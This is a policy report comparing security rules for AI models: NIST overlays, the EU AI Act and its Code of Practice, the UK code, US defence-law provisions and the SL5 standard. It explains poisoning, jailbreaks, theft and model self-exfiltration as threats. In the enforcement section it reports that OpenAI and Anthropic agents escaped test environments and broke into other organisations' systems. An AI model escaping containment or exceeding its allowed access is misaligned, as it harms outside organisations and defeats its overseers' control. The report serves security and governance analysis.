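NIST would have to revise some of its guidance before applying it to a frontier developer. Its predictive overlay applies SC-07(10), the control against data exfiltration, only to models in service and under maintenance. NIST reasons that data theft may do less harm during development and training, and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it at those stages. That is reasonable for a manufacturer's maintenance model, but a frontier model's weights are valuable well before release, and researchers need access to them throughout training.

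The misuse advice in AI 800-1 will be harder to map to SP 800-53, which mainly protects a system and its information from unauthorized access. Misuse can involve an authorized, paying customer who asks for help with a weapon. Some controls are relevant, such as filtering a model's outputs, but the developer must still decide what to filter. AI 800-1 also covers model theft, which should be easier to match to existing controls.

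NIST plans to release the developer volume after those on predictive and generative AI, and says the mapping depends on resources. Developers can use SP 800-218A in the meantime, but they have to work out the links to SP 800-53 themselves.

### Strengths and limits of the approach

NIST chose to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue because it expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and because many organisations already use the catalogue. RAND's findings support the first reason, since 33 of the 38 attack vectors it counted for reaching a model's weights were not specific to AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev also said that existing AI guidelines were often too general and that organisations needed ones they could assess consistently. SP 800-53 already has a companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A.

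According to Mondaq, contractors must already implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies. An agency that buys AI could therefore add an overlay to its contracts and use assessors who already know those controls. A completely new standard would need new assessors and procedures.

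Companies that do not sell to the government face no such requirement. NIST says that the overlays are voluntary and that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. In Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, lawyers suggest that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the Cyber AI Profile, which is also voluntary, as a benchmark for reasonable security. They could treat the overlays the same way, but only after NIST publishes them.

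The delay matters most for agents, because companies already use them but their volume comes last in the planned order. NIST has moved faster on incidents that AI agents cause during training and testing. On 16 October 2026, it published ten practices for such incidents with the NSA and CISA, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The larger limitation for frontier developers is that NIST's January outline starts from the moderate security baseline, even though a rival state's theft of a leading model could easily do the severe harm that FIPS 199 associates with high-impact systems. NIST intends to revisit this starting point. Moving to the high baseline would help, but developers would still have to decide how capable an attacker to prepare for.

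For SL4, RAND suggests limiting outbound data each year to a small percentage of the weights' total size. NIST's guidance on SC-07(10) recommends tests for data theft but sets no limit on how much data may leave. A developer could pass those tests and still have a connection fast enough for a thief to copy the whole model over time.

NIST's control catalogue allows stricter rules, and the SL5 standard is an overlay on it designed to defend against state attackers. For most organisations that fine-tune a model, NIST's approach should be enough once the guidance is complete. A frontier developer could use it to find neglected machines and missing records, but would have to choose much stricter values where the controls leave blanks and add safeguards against its own staff.

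## European and British security rules for AI

NIST's overlays are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, makes cybersecurity a legal duty for two groups of AI developers. The Act leaves the details of how to carry out that duty to technical standards and codes of practice. Britain has no comparable law, but its government published a voluntary code, which the standards body ETSI later turned into a European standard.

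### Two duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act applies to systems classed as high-risk because their faults could endanger people's safety or rights. Software that screens job applications is one example, so the recruitment model in NIST's outline would be high-risk in Europe. Such systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Safeguards must suit each system's risks and context, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

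Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the legal text, which requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

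The article does not define "adequate", but recital 115, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft. It suggests protecting weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with digital and physical access controls, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, so a regulator could not fine a developer just for ignoring one of these suggestions.

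Article 15 lists attacks on machine learning but does not mention physical infrastructure, which Article 55 mentions without listing any attacks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in both articles. One difficulty is that Article 15 treats robustness, which concerns errors and faults, separately from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks. A developer who sees only a wrong answer may not know which kind of problem caused it. For example, a vision system might misread a road sign because of fog, which is a robustness problem, or because someone put a sticker on the sign, which is a security problem.

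### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A company that decides for itself what "resilient" or "adequate" means will not know whether a regulator agrees until there is an investigation. Harmonised standards reduce this uncertainty. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for a particular law, and can cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

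The presumption covers only those requirements. It can also be challenged, so it does not protect a company that documented its compliance but did not follow the standard in practice.

No harmonised standard exists yet for Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Until one does, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, but only compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A developer that uses neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

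### The draft standard for high-risk systems

Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the security standard for Article 15. The draft, prEN 18282, appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Under the draft, the developer first lists the system's assets and the circumstances in which people will use it. The developer then identifies weaknesses and threats, judges the risks, chooses safeguards, tests them and documents the results.

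The draft has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15. For example, to guard against someone inserting false hiring records into its training data, a supplier of recruitment software might check where new records come from (prevent) and look for sudden changes in the model's recommendations (detect). If it finds a problem, it might suspend the affected version (respond), retrain the model on clean data (resolve) and limit how much any one batch of records can influence the next version (control). The draft then sets out tests for poisoning, evasion, loss of confidentiality and other attacks, with criteria for deciding whether the results are good enough.

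A developer may use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation. This is sensible because nobody can prove most AI defences secure, but an assessor then has to judge the justification as well as check that it exists.

The draft standard prEN 18282 counts model theft as an attack on confidentiality, whether the thief copies the weights directly or reconstructs them through queries. But it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a supplier could follow it carefully and still lose its model through a stolen password. According to its introduction, the draft should be used alongside ordinary security standards. An annex recommends, but does not require, bringing AI into the company's general security management.

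CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than originally planned. DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft's catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Even after publication, the standard would not give any presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it.

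Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026, about five months before the standard's planned publication. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. If the standards bodies keep to their date, companies will have almost 11 months to apply the standard before the first deadline. The delay makes it more likely that companies will know what the law requires before they have to comply, but it also means that Article 15 does not yet require anyone to protect a recruitment or credit system from poisoning.

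The postponement does not affect the duty in Article 55, which has applied to developers of the most capable models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

Most of the detail on Article 55 is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a July 2025 document that independent experts wrote for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

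Each signatory must first write down a security goal stating which attackers its safeguards should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and take account of the models' current and expected capabilities. A March 2025 draft had required developers to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final measure describes the attackers without referring to RAND's levels.

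The change may make little practical difference to protection against crime syndicates and insiders, because SL3 is meant to stop them and the final wording also covers them. It matters more for attacks by states, because a signatory has to plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it "expects" one, and the Code initially leaves that judgement to the developer. A company with one of the world's leading models could hardly claim to expect no interest from states, but it could plan for a routine state operation (RAND's SL4) rather than a top-priority one (SL5).

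An appendix lists the safeguards in five groups.

| Area | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules for portable storage devices, prompt software updates |
| Protecting stored weights | A register of every device and place that holds a copy, strong encryption, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, confidential computing where appropriate |
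| Restricting software that can reach the weights | Named permissions reviewed at least every six months, security review of the code, limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, isolation that stops a model from copying itself out, checks for tampering with training data |
| Checking that the safeguards work | Outside reviews where necessary, frequent attack exercises, rewards for people who report flaws, monitoring for intruders |

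Many of these measures, including the register of copies and the output limits, resemble RAND's. Unusually for a document of this kind, the Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, because a capable model might try to copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage the developer's work.

The Code sets few numbers, however. It asks developers to limit outbound data and the number of people who may copy the weights, but unlike RAND, it gives no figure for either. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, and may introduce safeguards in stages as their models become more capable. These allowances help companies with unusual systems, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare signatories.

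A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. RAND left open-weight models out of its study for a similar reason. As public models improve, more private ones will qualify for the exemption, and developers will have an incentive to judge their own models inferior. A model that is weaker on average may still be better at one dangerous task.

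Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For a serious breach of cybersecurity, including the theft of weights, the developer must file its first report within five days of learning of it. That period doesn't start until the developer notices the breach, and Google didn't notice Linwei Ding's theft for months.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The large Chinese developers were not on the list.

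### The British code and ETSI's standard

On 31 January 2025 the UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. It is voluntary and covers AI systems from a small firm's chatbot to a frontier model. Its 13 principles are organised by the stages of a system's life cycle.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible for the system |
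| Development | Identify, track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
| Deployment | Give users and others affected the information they need |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates; monitor how the system behaves |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

Each principle has provisions for particular groups. Provision 5.1, for example, requires developers, system operators and data custodians to maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on and connect to one another. A data custodian is a person or organisation that controls the data's quality and permission to use it.

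An inventory would have helped in several of the cases already described. A team that knew LiteLLM was among its components could have searched its machines as soon as the warning came out. A developer could also use an inventory to find the servers that hold its weights. However, the provision sets no schedule for updating the inventory and no limit on the number of copies of a model.

The code's last stage covers retiring or transferring a model, which many security lists leave out. A company that retires a model may forget about its old training data, backup files and test servers, and a thief can use a retired model as easily as a current one. The code asks companies to delete such material securely when they shut a system down, and to handle it properly when they transfer a model to someone else.

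The government wanted the code to become an international standard and took it to ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in spring 2025. It then published a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles and five stages. National standards bodies had to approve it, so it has wider support than a document from one government, and a buyer anywhere can write it into a contract.

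EN 304 223 works best as a baseline for organisations that have no AI security programme yet. It does not specify which class of attacker a frontier developer should prepare for. It also does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the Act's standards. British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU will therefore need to watch prEN 18282 as well, which BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment in May 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026).

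### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

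Procedural rules for these powers followed on 10 August. They cover how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts and how it runs cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of the rules would have let the Commission inspect model weights and the machines that host them. Such an inspection would show far more than a written policy, but it could also create a new way to obtain the weights if inspectors took copies away. It would be safer for inspectors to work on the developer's machines under the same limits as its staff.

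The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of the requests concerned copyright and training data. About ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and security, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty and security, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that these questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent external testing, and monitoring after release.

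Virkkunen later said the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). During the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that, by her account, the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According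 to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the two had changed their security practices since.

In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine under these rules or said publicly what it would count as "adequate" security.

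### Does the duty cover models in testing?

Lawyers have objected that the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This broad reading could lead to the first court cases under the Act, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

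Under the definition's wording, the companies have a serious argument when a model is unreleased. Their argument is weaker when they are retesting a model already on sale, since that model has been placed on the market. The official's reply also creates a problem for preventing theft. If the duty began only when something escaped, a developer would have no obligation to secure an unreleased model until the damage had been done.

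The recital, by contrast, calls for protecting a model throughout its life, though it adds "if appropriate". Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised to protect unreleased weights in any case. The scope of the legal duty matters more for a non-signatory such as Meta, which has made no such promise under the Code.

### The legal duty and the voluntary codes

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. On security, the first complaint is hard to accept, because the Code's list of measures gives developers more certainty than the Act's word "adequate" alone. The second has more merit, because Article 55 does not mention six-monthly reviews of permissions or a register of copies. But a developer may achieve the same result by other means, and it still has a duty under the Act if it refuses to sign.

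Google signed, but warned that some requirements could expose trade secrets. That risk is real, because a full description of a company's defences would help an attacker. The Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* notes that the draft procedures also required outside experts to protect it. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The first requests do not fit that accusation well, since they also went to companies in Europe and Asia, including Chinese ones.

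Other critics want stricter enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 are fewer than half the security staff that a single developer would need under RAND's SL4 benchmark.

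Companies face no penalty for ignoring the UK code, whereas a developer that ignores Article 55 risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. Yet the UK code sets more specific tasks than Article 55 does, and the EU's Code of Practice sets more again. The European arrangement could work well if the Commission used the Code's measures to decide what security is adequate for all developers, whether or not they signed it. For the most capable models, the Commission would also have to decide when a developer should expect an attack by a state, which the Code leaves open.

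## What the US Congress asked of the NSA and the Pentagon

Congress told the NSA to write security guidance for AI developers and told the Pentagon to set security terms for its own suppliers. Unlike the European Union, it has not given AI developers a general security duty. Both orders are in the annual defence law, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. The order to the NSA began as a more ambitious bill.

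### The playbook bill

Representative Darin LaHood introduced that bill on 11 June 2025, according to Congress.wiki (2025). The text of U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have required the NSA's director to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting certain AI technologies from theft. The work would have gone to the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. The playbook had to cover five things:

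1. Weak points in advanced AI data centres and at leading developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems do not share.
2. Components and information that would help a thief build similar technology, including models and core insights about how to train, run and engineer them.
3. Ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
4. Any levels of security that would require the government to take a substantial part in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.
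5. How the government would take part at those levels, including a hypothetical project to build such systems "in a highly secure governmental environment".

The playbook was to protect "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI whose theft would, in the director's judgement, gravely threaten national security. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in offensive hacking, persuasion, research, self-improvement, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters.

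This test depends on what a model can do, whereas the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk from the amount of computation used in training. A capability test can catch a model that needed little computing power to train. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, which is late to start protecting its weights.

The bill's definition of theft included copying architectures and core algorithmic insights as well as weights. Its list of methods included "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover unauthorised distillation. The bill focused on theft by states and other well-resourced groups.

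The NSA would have had to read developers' safety policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the places where companies build AI. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect AI models from nation-states, a description that fits RAND. Congress would have received a first report after 90 days and a final one after 270, with a version for the public.

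### The hypothetical government project

For the government-run project, the NSA would have had to consider at least the following:

- cybersecurity protocols and access control
- protection of model weights
- insider threats, including staff vetting and security clearances
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage
- plans for emergencies

The bill called only for a description. It stated that the fourth element, on levels of security that need government involvement, did not authorise or require any regulation.

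The main argument for such a project is that a company would probably need the government's help to stop a leading state's best effort, as RAND argued about SL5. A government can investigate staff more deeply than an employer can, and it can warn a site that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it.

There are also good reasons for caution. Security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers. A sealed government site would suit training and testing better than serving millions of customers, so a company that wanted to sell the model would still have to move the weights somewhere less secure. A government that held the most capable model would gain a great deal of power, and protecting the site from foreign spies would not limit how the government used the model.

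These are mostly objections to building the site. A written description would not have committed anyone to anything, and it would have given Congress something to examine before an emergency forced a quick decision. To be useful for that, however, it would also have needed to cover the project's cost, its effect on the speed of research, and who would control the finished model, none of which were on the bill's list.

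### What survived in section 6601

Senator Todd Young introduced a Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), in November 2025. It already lacked the fourth and fifth elements and called for "guidance" instead of a playbook. The following month, Congress enacted a shorter text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

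| Subject | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | In AI data centres and at developers | In covered AI and its supply chain | In advanced AI technologies |
| Sensitive elements | Models, core insights and related information | Parts of the supply chain | Parts of the supply chain, development or product life cycle |
| Defensive strategies | Detect, prevent, respond | Identify, protect, detect, respond, recover, with specific measures | The same five tasks, without specific measures |
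| Levels needing government involvement | Yes | No | No |
| Government-run project | Yes, as a description | No | No |
| Harm covered | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States and other well-resourced groups | States |
| AI covered | Defined by dangerous capabilities | Defined by dangerous capabilities | "Advanced", with no definition in the new text |
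| Work with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Public version | Required | Required | Not required |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

Section 6601 keeps the first three elements in some form and improves on the House bill in two ways. It covers sabotage, so the NSA must also consider attackers who want to corrupt a model rather than copy it. It also makes the guidance one of the permanent functions of the NSA's centre and allows the director to update it, while the House bill provided for a single playbook that would soon have been out of date.

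The five defensive tasks match five of the six functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company that already organises its security around the framework could fit the NSA's advice into its existing plans.

Section 6601 leaves out non-state attackers, but this probably makes little difference, since most defences against an intelligence service would also hinder a criminal gang. The missing list of measures is more serious. The Senate bill had taken several items from the House's government project, such as protecting weights, vetting staff and catching spies, and turned them into advice for private developers. Section 6601 does not mention model weights, so the NSA could fulfil it with general advice on threats to AI.

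The most important loss from the House bill is probably its deadlines, which would have required the final report to reach Congress by 14 September 2026. Section 6601 requires the NSA to publish its guidance but does not specify when, and the director may issue it at a classified level to chosen recipients. Congress can still ask about progress, but the section does not require the NSA to report it unprompted.

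Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can break into well-defended networks better than human experts. The House bill would have required the NSA to decide whether such a model was a covered technology and to identify any level of security at which the government should step in. Under section 6601, the developer may receive useful advice, but the NSA does not have to tell it how much security is enough or when to ask for help.

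### Why Congress dropped the rest

Negotiators from the two intelligence committees described their agreement in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The statement discusses other AI provisions but does not mention section 6601 or explain why the playbook's last two elements were dropped. It refers to a classified annex that describes the committees' intentions in detail, so an explanation may exist but be classified.

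The House Intelligence Committee approved its intelligence bill by voice vote on 10 September 2025 and formally reported it on 28 November, according to Plural Policy's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The reported text, the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), had a section called "AI security playbook" less than three weeks before the final law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's July report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), instead describes a research test-bed at the NSA's centre where the agency could work on security with frontier companies and researchers.

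Section 6601 looks like a compromise between the House and Senate proposals. It includes the written guidance the House wanted and allows the director to lend computing resources to outside partners, which resembles a small part of the Senate's test-bed. A compromise could explain why the text shrank, but it does not show whether anyone objected to the government project itself.

### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contractors

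Companies don't have to follow NSA guidance. The Pentagon has more influence over its suppliers because it can refuse to buy from them. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) uses that influence by requiring the secretary of defence to develop a security framework for AI and then change the Pentagon's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

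The framework covers computer and physical security. It must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, as well as staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes the SP 800-53 catalogue, and extend the Pentagon's existing schemes. One of these is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, through which the Pentagon checks whether contractors protect sensitive defence information.

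Security under the framework must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. The strictest tier must offer protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's term for systems used in areas such as intelligence, military command and weapons. That standard is much higher than the moderate baseline from which NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI starts, but it is imprecise. National security systems vary widely in how well they are protected, and the section does not specify a class of attacker that the tier must stop.

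The section's scope includes a model's weights, source code, and training data, details of how it was developed, and software for testing whether it is trustworthy. The Pentagon has to adapt the requirements to each contractor's role. A cloud company that only hosts a model would have to secure the stored weights and the machines that run them, while the model's developer would also have to protect its data and methods.

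These rules could improve security well beyond the Pentagon. To protect the weights of a model sold to both the military and the public, a developer would have to secure every copy, because a thief could take an identical file from the commercial servers.

However, the definition covers only systems that the Pentagon has acquired. A developer's newest model, still in training and perhaps more valuable than anything on sale, could fall outside the rules until the Pentagon buys it. A company can also avoid the rules completely by not taking defence work. The EU's Article 55 is vague, but it applies whether or not a developer has a government customer.

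### Weighing security against speed

When the Pentagon sets requirements under Section 1513, it must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing the development and deployment of AI, which is an unusual instruction for a security law. It must also consider the effect on US technological leadership and, where feasible, make the trade-offs between competing requirements transparent.

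The instruction is reasonable in principle. For example, a rule that stopped researchers from reading weights directly would slow some debugging, and the Pentagon should know by how much before it imposes the rule on every contractor. A needlessly strict rule could also lead a good supplier to leave the defence market.

The burden of security is easier to measure than its benefit. A contractor can estimate how many weeks a new procedure will add to a project, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much it reduces the chance that a foreign state steals the model, since RAND's estimates are rough and successful thefts may stay hidden. An official who relied on the firmest numbers would therefore tend to choose too little security. The country can also lose its technological lead through theft. The Pentagon should count that loss when it considers US leadership, and the section's wording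 allows this.

### What the two agencies owed and what the NSA has published

In section 1513, the U.S. Congress required the secretary to send the congressional defence committees an update on the framework's progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the update. Nor would the update bind contractors, who will have new obligations only when the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules or its contracts.

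A neighbouring provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for the AI that the Pentagon itself uses. It had the same 180-day limit, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the policy must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The two sections need to complement each other, because a contractor's protections are of limited use if the military then runs the model on a poorly secured network.

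The NSA has published several documents on AI security since the law passed. Its supply-chain guidance appeared in March 2026. On 30 April, NSA (2026) announced that it had joined an Australian agency and others in issuing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on the risks of AI systems that act on their own. On 22 June, according to the NSA, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies called for swift action on AI's effect on cyber risk. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The distillation advisory followed in September, and the practices for incidents caused by AI agents in October.

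These documents overlap with section 6601. The supply-chain guidance concerns the second element, and the distillation advisory describes one form of theft in detail. But their advice on choosing suppliers, adopting agents and spotting suspicious customers is not a plan for protecting a frontier developer's weights from a state's intelligence service. The NSA may have given developers fuller advice in private, which section 6601 allows. That would help the companies that received it, but buyers and outside researchers could not use it to judge whether a developer's defences were adequate.

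### The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee has since returned to the test-bed in its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In August it recommended that the full Senate pass the bill, in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House committee approved its own bill in July. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before any of the Senate's provisions could become law.

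Section 704 would require the NSA's centre to offer company and university researchers a subsidised place to study AI security. Developers could let them test a model there before release, in a secure environment. The NSA could restrict publication only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information, and it would share relevant findings with developers as voluntary guidance. Testing before release could reveal weaknesses while they are easier to fix, but it depends on developers' consent, and those with the weakest security may be the least willing to take part. A test-bed that held several companies' unreleased models would also be an attractive target, so it would need protection at least as good as the companies' own.

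The section would amend the same part of the law as section 6601, but would not add a deadline for the guidance or bring back the government project. It also needs redrafting, because it would put the test-bed in the numbered paragraph that now covers the guidance without correcting the cross-references. The existing order to publish guidance would then refer to the test-bed.

Section 710 concerns flaws that the government finds itself. When a US agency discovers a flaw unknown to a product's maker, it can tell the maker so that the flaw gets fixed, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. Agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a policy from November 2017. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the NSA would have to report whether the process works for flaws in AI systems. The bill's definition of these flaws includes poisoning, evasion,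 model theft and attacks on a model's safety mechanisms. If the process fell short and a review of such flaws was in the public interest, the NSA would have 30 more days to set up that review.

The Senate committee also wants to know whether reviewing AI flaws would flood companies with notices. This is a risk because thousands of differently worded prompts may get past the same safeguard. Reviewers would have to group such prompts by their common cause and decide which causes to deal with first. The section does not specify how. Reviewers could start with flaws that expose the weights of the most capable models or let an attacker alter them unnoticed, instead of sorting by CVSS base score.

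The NSA would also have to brief Congress on whether AI tools that quickly find flaws change the case for disclosing them. They probably strengthen it, because a flaw the US keeps secret could become a danger to the country once rivals find it too, and AI tools could help them find it sooner. As an illustration, if rivals have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw independently, the US has a 54% chance of still being the only one that knows about it after a year. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the US's chance falls to 7%.

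One weakness of section 710 is that the NSA would evaluate a process in which it has an interest, since it uses secret flaws to gather intelligence. The bill requires it to consult the CIA and the FBI, which may also want to keep flaws secret, and lets the NSA's director decide whether to consult anyone else. If the bill also required the NSA to consult CISA, the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, the NSA would hear the case for disclosing flaws.

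Section 701 would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI suppliers to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The trial would cover attempts to extract a model's abilities and to sabotage its supply chain, but could not be used to set security standards. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in August that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI companies about foreign spying, and directed counterintelligence officials and the FBI to offer the companies briefings. A developer that learned which of its employees a foreign intelligence service was approaching could act without waiting for the NSA's guidance or the Pentagon's new rules.

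## The SL5 standard for the most sensitive models

When RAND defined SL5 in 2024, it judged SL5 impossible to reach at the time. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published the first public draft of a standard for reaching it. The draft is for models that a leading state might treat as a top priority for theft or sabotage.

### The task force and its draft

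The task force dates from March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner led it within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms took part in the technical work. The six authors thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but add that these people do not necessarily endorse the draft.

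The draft and a web edition updated on 4 June are both version 0.1. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in 10 families. The task force was planning the next version, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

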